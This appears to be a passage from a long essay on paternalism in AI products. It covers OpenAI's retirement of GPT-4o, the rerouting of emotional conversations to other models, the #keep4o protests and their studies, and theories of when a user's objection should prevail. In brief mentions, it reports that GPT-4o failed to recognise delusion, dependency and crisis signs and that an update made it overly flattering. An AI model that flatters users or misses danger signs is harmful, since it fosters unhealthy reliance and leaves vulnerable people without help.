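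Wan's request most resembles the cases where the rule is sound but the user pleads for an exception. Models were least helpful in those cases, at 22.7%, but ChatGPT reportedly said yes to Wan immediately. Their conversation history may explain the difference, since each request in the study was a single message from a stranger, while Wan had confided in ChatGPT for two years. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same request with and without a long, friendly history. If the history alone changed the answer, the model would be responding to familiarity rather than to the user's reasons.

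## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the rerouting of emotional conversations

Bowen Wan told ChatGPT that she saw it as a friend. Other users grew attached to GPT-4o in particular, which OpenAI withdrew twice. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. The objections from its users raise a new difficulty, because GPT-4o had helped create their wish to have it back.

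### Four changes and OpenAI's reasons for them

| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o and other older models | A simpler and more capable product |
| August 8 to 12, 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying users | Complaints from users |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT sends some emotional messages to other models | Better care for people in distress |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Low use, improved replacements, and focus on popular models |

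OpenAI gave no warning when it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, and that conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, OpenAI's interface for building other products. OpenAI said in its release notes that GPT-5 simplified ChatGPT by combining the company's best models into one system that switched between them automatically.

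Shortly before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month it listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. But it did not say that it had removed GPT-4o because of these concerns. Sam Altman announced the model's return within a day, and VentureBeat reported that every paying user then got it by default, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to protect attached users, it would have made little sense to restore it to everyone paying $20 a month, since paying doesn't show that someone can use it safely.

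On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT fifteen days later. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand because free users could not choose the model. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima reported that subscribers had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat, and estimated that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

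The announcement gave no safety reason for the retirement. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* called this concern central, but the Journal described it only as part of the reason. If the Journal's account is right, the retirement was partly paternalistic, and OpenAI told its users only the commercial reason.

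If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only to protect users, it would be hard to explain why some customers kept access. Developers could still use the model through the API, and business and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI may have thought these uses were less risky than conversations with a companion, but it did not say so.

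### How users experienced the rerouting

OpenAI presented the rerouting as a protective measure. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025, the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working out a reply, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

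A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore write something emotional and get a reply from a different model in the same chat, and GPT-4o might then answer the next message. In late September, after users complained, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system, that switches were temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

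Users could therefore confirm a switch only if they already suspected one. This fell short of Altman's promise, in an August post quoted by Willison (2025), that OpenAI would make it more transparent which model was answering. OpenAI had announced the routing in advance, but few people read a company's blog before discussing personal matters with its chatbot.

Turley's description, "sensitive and emotional topics", was also broader than the example in the announcement. It would include a calm conversation about a parent's death. The soft paternalist case for stepping in during a crisis does not apply to a conversation like that. Users could not tell whether signs of a crisis or merely an emotional topic had triggered a switch.

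On October 3, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages sent to GPT-5's automatic mode or to a model without extended reasoning to an updated GPT-5 Instant. This model answered faster and, according to OpenAI, handled distress as well as the reasoning model did. Users who had chosen GPT-4o still had their sensitive messages answered by a different model. In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan to reasoning models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI described this as a way to "maximize choice", and it also saved money.

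### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% expressed practical dependence and 27% personal attachment, while only 6% expressed both. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. Another had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui."

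Lai also searched the posts for language about losing a choice. Among posts that contained it, 27.7% made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Language of grief and betrayal was not significantly more common in these posts. Only 31 posts used coercive words such as "forced", and 51.6% of those mentioned rights. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but the correlation cannot establish it, partly because describing a change as "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights.

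Wu followed the movement for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 57,419 had enough content to classify. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted them by main theme.

| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and users' trust in it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organizing the campaign | 10.9% |
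| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o's distinctive value | 9.5% |
| Routing and other changes to the model's behavior | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear main theme | 22.8% |

Wu separately classified the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, which appeared in 22,879 posts. The most common was trust or a continuing relationship (36.7% of these posts), followed by the model's style or the quality of its answers (30.6%), users' rights (29.3%), and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28.2%). A post could contain two reasons. Attachment to the model was therefore only one of several common reasons for the protest.

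Both samples come from people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, and some posted often. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. The samples show which arguments the movement made, but not how many ChatGPT users agreed with them. Wu's percentages are also provisional, because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons. In that check of 200 posts, five models and one human reader agreed reasonably well on the main categories.

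### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim in March 2026 by comparing GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six measures, three of which are shown here.

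| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: recognizing and validating feelings | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection: noticing danger and responding to it | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety: leaving professional matters to professionals | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115). The newer models were better at noticing danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional, and both differences were statistically significant. The remaining measures were reliability, consistency and keeping appropriate boundaries between person and machine. Only reliability differed significantly, with GPT-4o scoring highest.

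GPT-4o had some serious failures that the averages don't show. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described distress, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In another conversation, in which a lonely retiree gradually became dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed. A user who found GPT-4o comforting could not easily have noticed what it was missing.

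Keeman and Keeman suggest that people missed GPT-4o because its replies varied more, so users remembered the best ones. This is doubtful because, in their own data, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, yet people were not as fond of it. They respond that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true but leaves their explanation untested.

Users may still have noticed a real change. Average scores near 9 out of 10 leave little room for one model to stand out, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models were equal. GPT-5-mini was smaller than the main version of GPT-5, and the scripted conversations left out the months of shared history that many people said they missed. The scoring software belongs to a company founded by one of the researchers, and no human experts checked its scores. In response to complaints about warmth, OpenAI changed the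 personality of later models and let users adjust it.

### Emotional reliance and users' wellbeing

OpenAI distinguishes emotional reliance from heavy use. It is concerned about people who show signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. The company warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its figures could change significantly.

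Clinicians working with OpenAI found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Across this and other mental-health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another about what a good reply was only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI reports that the August 15 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on its automated test for emotional reliance, meaning it met the company's later standard only about half the time, while the October version scored 0.976. The test used deliberately hard cases, and everyday replies would have done better. Still, the August score is another reason to doubt that the first withdrawal of GPT-4o, when GPT-5 replaced it that month, was mainly a safeguard.

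In late October OpenAI also added a rule to its Model Spec discouraging language that could increase isolation or emotional reliance. It put the rule at root level, so users cannot switch it off even if they want a companion that uses such language.

These measures assess what a chatbot writes and don't show whether its users are better off. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The trial also took place before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and none of the three #keep4o studies tracked how people fared without the model.

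### Preferences formed by a product

One argument is that users' wish to keep GPT-4o should be discounted as evidence that it was good for them, because using it had made them want it. On this view, a product that can create demand for itself will have eager defenders whether or not it benefits them, so their eagerness doesn't count in its favor.

GPT-4o's users had gained a new desire, whereas the worry about adaptive preferences among platform drivers is that they may have lowered their hopes because their options were poor. There is some reason to be suspicious of how GPT-4o's users gained this desire. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model too flattering, and flattery can make someone enjoy a conversation without improving anything else in their life.

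But the argument goes too far if it discredits every preference that comes from experience. People usually come to love opera only after hearing it, and they can miss only friends they have met. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill treated people who have experienced two pleasures as the best judges of which is better. Protesters who had tried GPT-5 could claim to be such judges, although many had used it for only a few days. It matters that a preference came from using a product when the product also damages the person's ability to judge it, and that damage needs separate evidence.

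The comparison with addiction favors OpenAI most. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wishes not to be moved by the craving. According to Salon (2025), Altman worried in August 2025 about a similar conflict in people who want to step away from ChatGPT and feel that they cannot. Helping these users cut back is hardly paternalistic, because they want to do so themselves. The protesters, however, mostly said that they wanted GPT-4o and were glad to want it.

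Many of these users described their relationship with GPT-4o as a friendship. Friends also change what people want, and losing one hurts, so grief at GPT-4o's removal does not show addiction. But a friend has interests of their own, may disagree, and does not usually charge a monthly fee. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's character overnight and earned money when people kept subscribing. Users who know this can still value the relationship, much as people value a therapist they pay, but the comparison does not hold for users who don't know it.

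For others, GPT-4o was mainly a habit. Someone who had spent months learning how to get good drafts from it would lose the benefit of that effort by switching to GPT-5, even if the new model was just as capable. Their preference for GPT-4o should weaken as they learn to use GPT-5. If it doesn't, they may have been right that GPT-4o was better.

Altman also gave a broader test of harm in the post, reproduced by Kellogg (2025). He worried about people who feel better after each conversation but drift away from their longer-term wellbeing, "however they define it". That phrase makes the user's own goals the standard. If someone wanted to make friends and now cancels plans so they can talk to the chatbot, that is evidence of harm. Long hours of use are weaker evidence, especially for a housebound person who would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

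OpenAI could have gathered much better evidence when it retired the model. It could have taken willing GPT-4o users, excluding anyone at serious risk, and let a randomly chosen half keep the model for three more months. It could then have asked both groups about their sleep, loneliness, time with other people, and wish to use chatbots less. Distress in the first two weeks after losing GPT-4o would be little evidence either way, since people suffer when they lose good things as well as bad ones. If those who lost it were doing better after three months than those who kept it, the attachment was probably harmful, but if they were doing worse, the protesters would have a strong case.

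Asking people after three months whether they still wanted GPT-4o would be less useful, because a "no" would make the withdrawal look successful whatever the reason for it. Some people might have come to see the harm, while others might have persuaded themselves that they never needed the model, like Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

### When an objection is treated as a symptom

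Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quoted people who described GPT-4o as a partner or best friend, and responded, "These people need help". The same article took at face value the complaint of a subscriber who had used eight models for different tasks and lost them overnight, although the people attached to GPT-4o had also lost a product they relied on.

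The protesters had a good reply to this kind of dismissal, which is that it lets no response count in the user's favor. OpenAI can take acceptance of GPT-4o's withdrawal as agreement, while a critic can take an objection as proof of dependence, and a stronger objection as stronger proof. In Wu's sample, 12.9% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, including portrayals of users as addicted or delusional.

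A claim that a user is dependent can avoid this trap if it rests on something other than the user's objection. The person who makes the claim should say in advance what would count against it, such as a full social life, unchanged sleep, or an easy week without the chatbot. Even a dependent GPT-4o user can be right about routing, just as someone addicted to painkillers can be right that a doctor has prescribed the wrong dose.

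An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" raised a different doubt in August 2025, writing that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o", according to Kellogg. Another commentator replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written them. If roon was right, the messages are weaker evidence of what users would have said unaided. But the senders could still have meant them, just as people who use chatbots to write job applications still want the job. Talking briefly with the senders would have been a better way to find out what they wanted than guessing from their style.

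The protesters' testimony has limits as well. A user who wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression may have been right, but people cannot easily tell how they would have done without it. They also cannot see the warning signs the model missed in other people's conversations. Taking an objection seriously means treating it as evidence and checking it for error as carefully as one would check OpenAI's claims.

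### Notice, choice and disclosure

Protesters could object both to losing GPT-4o and to how OpenAI had withdrawn it. In Wu's sample, 27,560 posts contained a demand. Access to GPT-4o was the only demand in 19% of these posts and was not among the demands in 58%. The most common demand, found in 46%, was that OpenAI explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility for the effects.

The complaint about losing GPT-4o is the weaker of the two. A company that rents out software has no general duty to run every version forever, and old models take money and staff that could improve newer ones. Users who paid by the month had bought access for that month. Someone who had built a working routine or a friendship around GPT-4o still had reason to be upset, but it is hard to argue that this gave them a permanent right to the model. Some protesters asked OpenAI to publish the model so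 that they could run it themselves. Publishing it would have spared OpenAI the cost of running it, but OpenAI would have lost the ability to correct a model it had found hard to make safe.

The complaint about notice is much stronger, and it holds whether or not the attachment was healthy. In August 2025 users had no time to finish a project, save a conversation or say goodbye. If OpenAI thought some of them were unhealthily attached, that was a reason to give more notice. Doctors usually reduce the dose gradually when a patient depends on a sedative, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

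The second time, users got fifteen days, which is hard to call "plenty of notice". OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3. A real danger could justify a short deadline, since each extra week would expose more people to it. But OpenAI had not publicly given danger as its reason, so users could not weigh or dispute that justification. Fortune (2026) reported that the host of a live podcast told Altman, a week before the retirement, that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. Altman did not directly mention the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more".

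OpenAI restored some choice by bringing GPT-4o back, then limited it again through routing. Of these steps, the routing comes closest to Dworkin's definition of paternalism. It overrode a selection that subscribers had made and paid for, without their individual consent, and OpenAI said the purpose was to give them better care. The lower rate of missed crises is a good reason to reroute a person in acute danger anyway, but OpenAI could have offered the other model to someone who was merely sad and let them decline.

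Safeguards can also work without replacing the model a user has chosen. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which help a model consider earlier signs of risk, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. If such a measure protects people about as well as routing does, it is preferable under Arneson's demand for proportion.

Disclosure would have been the easiest of the three to provide. ChatGPT could have shown the model's name above every reply, so that seeing a label would not imply that the system had detected signs of distress. A user who confided something painful and got an unexpectedly cool answer would at least have known that it came from a different model. Without the label, they might have concluded that the companion they trusted had pulled away.

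## Methods for deciding whether an objection should prevail

The volume of complaints is a poor guide to whether an objection is right, even though users' complaints brought GPT-4o back in August 2025. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed more careful methods. Some test the person's competence or add up costs and benefits. Others let users decide, through a default they can change, a limit they set earlier or a vote. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same user.

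### A competence threshold that rises with the stakes

Doctors often meet patients who refuse treatment meant to protect them. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a patient can be competent to make one decision but not another. Under their approach, an assessor checks whether the patient can understand and communicate the relevant information, can reason about the options, and has reasonably stable values on which to base a choice. The assessor then estimates how badly the choice could turn out compared with the alternatives. The worse the likely result, the more capacity the patient must show. If the patient shows enough, their choice stands, however foolish it looks; otherwise, someone else decides for them.

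Feinberg's standard of voluntariness rises in the same way but is broader, because it also covers missing information and outside pressure, which can affect people whose minds are working well.

The best argument for a threshold that moves with risk is that every test of competence overrules some competent people and fails to protect some incompetent ones. Kim and Berens, in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, imagine test scores from 0 (a coma) to 100 (perfect abilities), with a zone of uncertainty in between. A fixed threshold takes no account of risk, so they place it at the midpoint. Lowering the threshold for trivial decisions reduces the number of competent people overruled for little benefit, and raising it for dangerous decisions protects more people who cannot judge the danger.

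Weighing the harm prevented against the wrong done can favour overruling a person who is probably competent. Let *p* be the chance that the person is not competent, *H* the harm that overruling them would prevent, and *W* the wrong done by overruling a competent person. Overruling has the lower expected loss when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *H*). If *W* and *H* are both 10, *p* must be above 50%. If *W* stays at 10 and *H* rises to 90, *p* only has to be above 10%.

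A 10% threshold should cause some alarm, since about nine in ten of the people just above it would be competent. The calculation also treats *W* as fixed, but the wrong of overruling someone usually grows with the stakes. Overruling Ms B, the paralyzed patient who wanted her ventilator switched off, is much worse than overruling someone about a snack. If *W* rises to 90 along with *H*, the assessor must again be more than 50% sure.

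The main objection to a threshold of competence that rises with risk is that it can make a patient competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, even though the patient's understanding is the same in both cases. An assessor who dislikes a choice can also call it risky and demand more competence. Some critics would therefore keep the standard of competence fixed and require stronger evidence that the person meets it when the risk is high. For a chatbot, that would mean asking more questions before giving a dangerous answer, without expecting the user to reason better than other adults.

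### Defaults that users can switch off

In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends libertarian paternalism, a method he developed with the economist Richard Thaler. Designers work out what most people would choose if they were well informed, make that the default, and let anyone change it easily. They then check whether people are better off by their own standards. Sunstein compares this to a GPS device, which suggests a route but leaves the driver free to take another.

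The strongest argument for it is that no design is neutral, because every app must start with some setting and many people will keep it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites a study of employers who enrolled new staff in a pension plan unless the staff declined. More than 85% of new hires took part, nearly double the rate when staff had to sign up.

Willis doubts that this success will carry over to cases where a company profits when people leave the default. Her main example is a 2010 US rule that bars banks from charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer has agreed to pay them. The average fee had been $27, often for an overdraft of about $20, and regulators particularly wanted to protect people who overdrew repeatedly.

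Customers who overdrew most often were the most likely to give up the protection. A few months after the rule took effect, one large bank reported that 53% of customers who had overdrawn at least ten times a year had agreed to the fees, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. Banks had phoned frequent overdrafters at home and approached them in branches. In one survey, almost half of the customers who agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed.

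Some frequent overdrafters may have wanted overdraft coverage, since they had the most use for it. But the CFPB (2013), America's consumer finance regulator, found that the share of new account holders who agreed to it ranged from single digits at some banks to more than 40% at others. Customers probably don't differ that much between banks, so the way each bank presented the choice must have mattered.

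According to Willis, a default is likely to fail when the choice is confusing, people are unsure what they want, and a motivated company opposes the default and can reach the user. An AI company that earns more from longer conversations has a motive to oppose any safeguard that shortens them, and its product talks to the user all day. Willis suggests remedies such as a waiting period or an independent intermediary, but admits that these also restrict choice. A default strong enough to resist the company may no longer be easy to opt out of.

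### A cost-benefit test for asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test for rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and barely affect people who do not. They called such rules asymmetric paternalism. Whoever applies the test has to identify the mistake, estimate how many people make it, and put a figure on what the rule does for them and to everyone else. The rule passes if

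*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I* + ΔΠ > 0

Here *p* is the share of people who would make the mistake, *B* is the average benefit to each of them, and *C* is the average cost to each of the others. *I* is the cost per person of running the rule, and ΔΠ is the change in companies' profits per person.

The test should appeal to people who disagree about how rational humans are. Even someone who thinks mistakes are rare can accept a rule if *C*, the burden it places on careful people, is very small.

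The difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. Sunstein reports that some opponents of paternalism think people who eat too many brownies may simply like brownies. Likewise, a delivery rider who works a thirteenth hour may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged correctly that the rent matters more. The formula produces a definite answer either way, but the rider belongs under *B* in the first case and under *C* in the second.

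Counting profits can also make protecting poor customers from bank fees seem almost worthless. When a customer avoids a $27 fee, the customer gains $27 and the bank loses $27, so the two cancel unless a dollar counts for more when a poor customer has it than when the bank does.

### A ban compared with a default

Suppose an AI health app has 1,000 users, and 100 of them would each make a mistake costing them 50 when using one of its features. The other 900 would use it safely. For simplicity, assume the safeguard costs nothing to run and does not affect profits.

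Banning the feature prevents all 100 mistakes, a benefit of 50 each, or 5,000 in total. Each of the other 900 users loses 4, or 3,600 in total, so the net gain is 1,400. The company could instead block the feature by default and let users switch the block off. The 900 would then lose only 0.5 each, or 450 in total. If 40 of the 100 users who would make the mistake switch off the block and make it, the default prevents the other 60 mistakes, worth 3,000, and the net gain is 2,550.

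If *k* of the 100 switch it off, the default's net gain is 4,550 − 50*k*. The ban does better once *k* is more than 63.

| Users switching off, of the 100 who would make the mistake | Net gain from default | Net gain from ban |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 3,500 | 1,400 |
| 40 | 2,550 | 1,400 |
| 53 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| 63 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 66 | 1,250 | 1,400 |

In the overdraft case, real opt-out rates can fall on either side of this line. One bank reported a rate of 53% among its heaviest overdrafters, at which the default would still be better. Willis also cites a rate of 66% among heavy users at the banks where customers left the default most often, and at that rate the ban would be better.

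The overall opt-out rate is much less informative. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 users switch the block off. The company sees the same 10% opt-out rate whether 10 or 80 of them would make the mistake. But the default gains 4,050 in the first case and only 550 in the second, where the ban is much better.

Developers can measure who opts out by sorting users before launch according to signs of risk in their past use, then counting how many in each group switch the safeguard off. Randomly assigning users to different versions would show whether a version reduces harm or merely attracts more careful people. If the danger is serious, leaving one group unprotected would be wrong, but developers could still compare two protective designs. To measure harm outside the app, they would need follow-up surveys or health records that users had agreed to share.

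Testing might also reveal a better option than a plain default or a ban. Suppose 66 of the 100 would switch off the plain default, but only 40 would do so if they had to wait a day. Even if the wait doubled the default's burden on the other 900 users, to 1 each, the net gain would be 2,100, which is more than the ban or the plain default would produce.

Suppose that 20 of the 40 people who switch off the default understand the risk and still prefer to use the feature. They are not making a mistake, so the ban now prevents 80 mistakes and inconveniences 920 people. Its net gain falls from 1,400 to 320, while the default's gain barely changes, from 2,550 to 2,540. A company that treats every objection as an error will therefore overestimate the benefit of its bans.

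### Conly's defense of hard paternalism

The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, would decide whether to override an objection by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks, and she thinks this justifies far more coercion than most people accept. She would ban cigarettes and limit how much debt people can take on. If the man next to her were about to drink antifreeze, believing it was a sports drink, she would grab his arm even if he refused to believe her warning. Almost everyone would agree with her about the antifreeze. Conly argues that many everyday choices are essentially the same, because people seriously harm themselves through errors in thinking.

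She replies to those who would rather educate people that smokers have already heard the warnings. Someone who rides a motorcycle without a helmet may know the accident figures but be unable to picture life after a brain injury, so it is unclear whether that person counts as informed. She also cannot find a firm line between a tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable and a law against them. She concludes that if philosophers cannot say where voluntary choice ends, they should stop looking for the boundary and ask whether each restriction does more good than harm, counting the psychological burden of being restricted as a harm. She thinks nudges are "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people and still leave them free to ruin their health.

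Conly's position is hard paternalism by Feinberg's definition, since she would restrict smokers who are informed and competent in the ordinary sense. But she says she wants to help people achieve the goals they already have. She points out that society already requires prescriptions because most people lack the expertise to choose their own medication, even though they could read about the drugs themselves. Bowen Wan's attempt to manage her doses with ChatGPT is the kind of case Conly has in mind.

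The antifreeze example is more persuasive than the ones that follow it. The man does not want to drink antifreeze, whereas many smokers want both a long life and a cigarette. Banning cigarettes decides for smokers how much each of those goals should count, which goes beyond correcting an error about how to reach them. The lack of a sharp boundary also proves less than Conly suggests, because people can still tell clear cases apart.

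An AI company could not simply adopt her argument, because she assigns the power to coerce to a democratically elected government. Voters can remove legislators who ban too much, while a company's users can leave but have no vote on who sets its policies.

### Paternalism as an insult

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong object to paternalism on grounds that weighing costs and benefits cannot capture. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin argues that paternalists substitute their judgment for another person's, on a matter that person should control, because they think their own is better. This can be insulting even when the paternalist is right and the person benefits.

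On Shiffrin's account, an act can be paternalistic without taking away any liberty, so the account avoids the difficulty that Dworkin's definition had with chatbot refusals. A refusal is paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense if the company withholds the answer because it trusts its own judgment about the user's life more than the user's.

Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that paternalism is insulting because it involves a negative judgment about someone's ability to run their own life, even when they have the relevant information. He thinks this fails to treat them as a free and equal person who can form and pursue their own plans. Warning a user about a danger passes his test because it assumes the user can make good use of the facts, but blocking the user after they have understood the danger fails it. Quong regards paternalism as only presumptively wrong, so a strong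 enough reason could still justify it.

*Against Paternalism*, a libertarian essay, applies a similar argument to Conly's favorite example. Someone who wants to quit smoking still has reason to feel disrespected if a helper throws away their cigarettes over their protests. Bill Glod, a libertarian critic of paternalism, gives the best reply its defenders can make, which is that protecting a person's lasting commitments from a passing impulse may respect the capacities that make people worth respecting.

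Conly also replies that everybody makes these errors, including legislators. A seat-belt law binds the people who passed it, so it does not rank anyone below anyone else. This reply works less well for many AI safeguards. The managers who log a rider off after twelve hours, for example, do not have to stop their own work at the same time.

The risk of insult is also a reason not to judge users one at a time. A chatbot that decides a particular user cannot be trusted with an answer is judging that person, which a general ban does not do. Individual assessment can overrule fewer people than a ban, but those it misjudges have a stronger complaint.

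### Limits people set for themselves in advance

Overruling someone is much less insulting if they asked in advance to be overruled. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him when he begs for release. An AI user could similarly choose a limit while calm, and decide when it applies and how hard it should be to lift. The system would then enforce the limit even if the user later protested. The limit should have an end date and a way to lift it in an emergency.

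The main advantage of enforcing a limit the user set earlier is that the authority to overrule the user comes from the user. Sunstein points out that people choose whether to decide as well as what to decide, and that respecting a wish not to decide is not paternalistic. A person who asks a companion app to close at midnight has chosen not to decide then whether to keep using it.

Limits that people choose for themselves can change their behavior. In a study published in 2006, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a Philippine bank that offered 710 customers an account that locked their savings until a date or amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 customers accepted. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in a control group.

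More than 70% of the customers declined, and some of them may have needed the account most. Lassen and Mahler (2022) note in *Free to choose or free to lose* that only some people with self-control problems know they have them. Someone who does not expect to be tempted has no reason to ask for a limit.

The main philosophical objection is that a user's earlier self, who set the limit, has no obvious authority over their later self, who wants to lift it and may know more. A reasonable test is whether the user foresaw the objection when they set the limit. A user who sets a midnight limit expects to want "just ten more minutes," but a user whose father died that evening has a reason they did not foresee. The same problem arises in reverse when a user relaxes a medical limit in advance.

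### Votes, bargaining and consultation

When a limit works only if everyone keeps it, as in Mill's example of working hours, people have to decide on it together. The group must identify everyone the rule would bind or endanger, tell them what the rule is expected to do, and agree on a procedure before anyone knows the result. The organizers should publish separate results for the people most affected and set a date to reconsider the decision.

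A vote produces a binding answer but gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Bargaining better reflects how strongly people feel, because those who would lose heavily can ask for something in return. Consultation leaves the decision with the company but can still reveal problems early, as Samaritans might have found if it had asked the people Radar would scan. A company could make consultation more than a formality by saying beforehand what evidence would change its plan.

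The case for deciding collectively is that a fair procedure can give the losers a reason to accept the result, but a majority may be choosing a restriction for somebody else. Lassen and Mahler found a persistent difference in views between people a restriction would affect and people it would not. They analyzed a 2014 survey that asked 5,411 Danes whether the state should legislate to affect smoking, unhealthy eating, pension saving and interest-only mortgages. They linked the answers to official records on matters such as pensions and mortgages, so they did not have to rely entirely on self-reports.

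On all four subjects, people whose behavior the laws would target opposed them more than everyone else did. This was true even of people who said they had trouble with self-control, and a second survey found the same pattern across nine Western democracies. Supporters appeared to want to help the people concerned, and in health policy they also cared about the cost to taxpayers, but a large vote for a restriction is still weak evidence that the people it restricts want it.

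In the health app example, a vote could go wrong in the other direction. If everyone knew which group they were in and voted in their own interest, the ban would lose by 900 votes to 100, despite its net gain of 1,400. If nobody knew, each user would face a 10% chance of losing 50 without the ban and a 90% chance of losing 4 with it. The ban would then be worth an average of 1.4 to each user, so all 1,000 would have reason to prefer it to no safeguard. They would have more reason to vote for the default, which would be worth an average of 2.55 each with 40 of the 100 switching it off. People are therefore likely to vote more fairly on a safeguard before they learn whether it would restrict them.

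### What the public accepts

Public opinion cannot show that a restriction is justified, but it can show which kinds of restriction people are likely to resist. Urban (2025), in *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic preferences*, describes a study of 14,000 Americans for the Norwegian School of Economics. The study found wide support for correcting other people's mistakes and much less support for taking away their choice.

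*Free to Fail* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments in full. Each participant decided whether to step in for a worker who was about to choose between a sure $4 and a gamble that paid $10 or nothing with equal chance. The worker was mistaken about the odds and preferred the gamble, but participants knew the worker would take the $4 if correctly informed. Some participants could tell the worker the true odds, while others could only remove the choice and award the $4.

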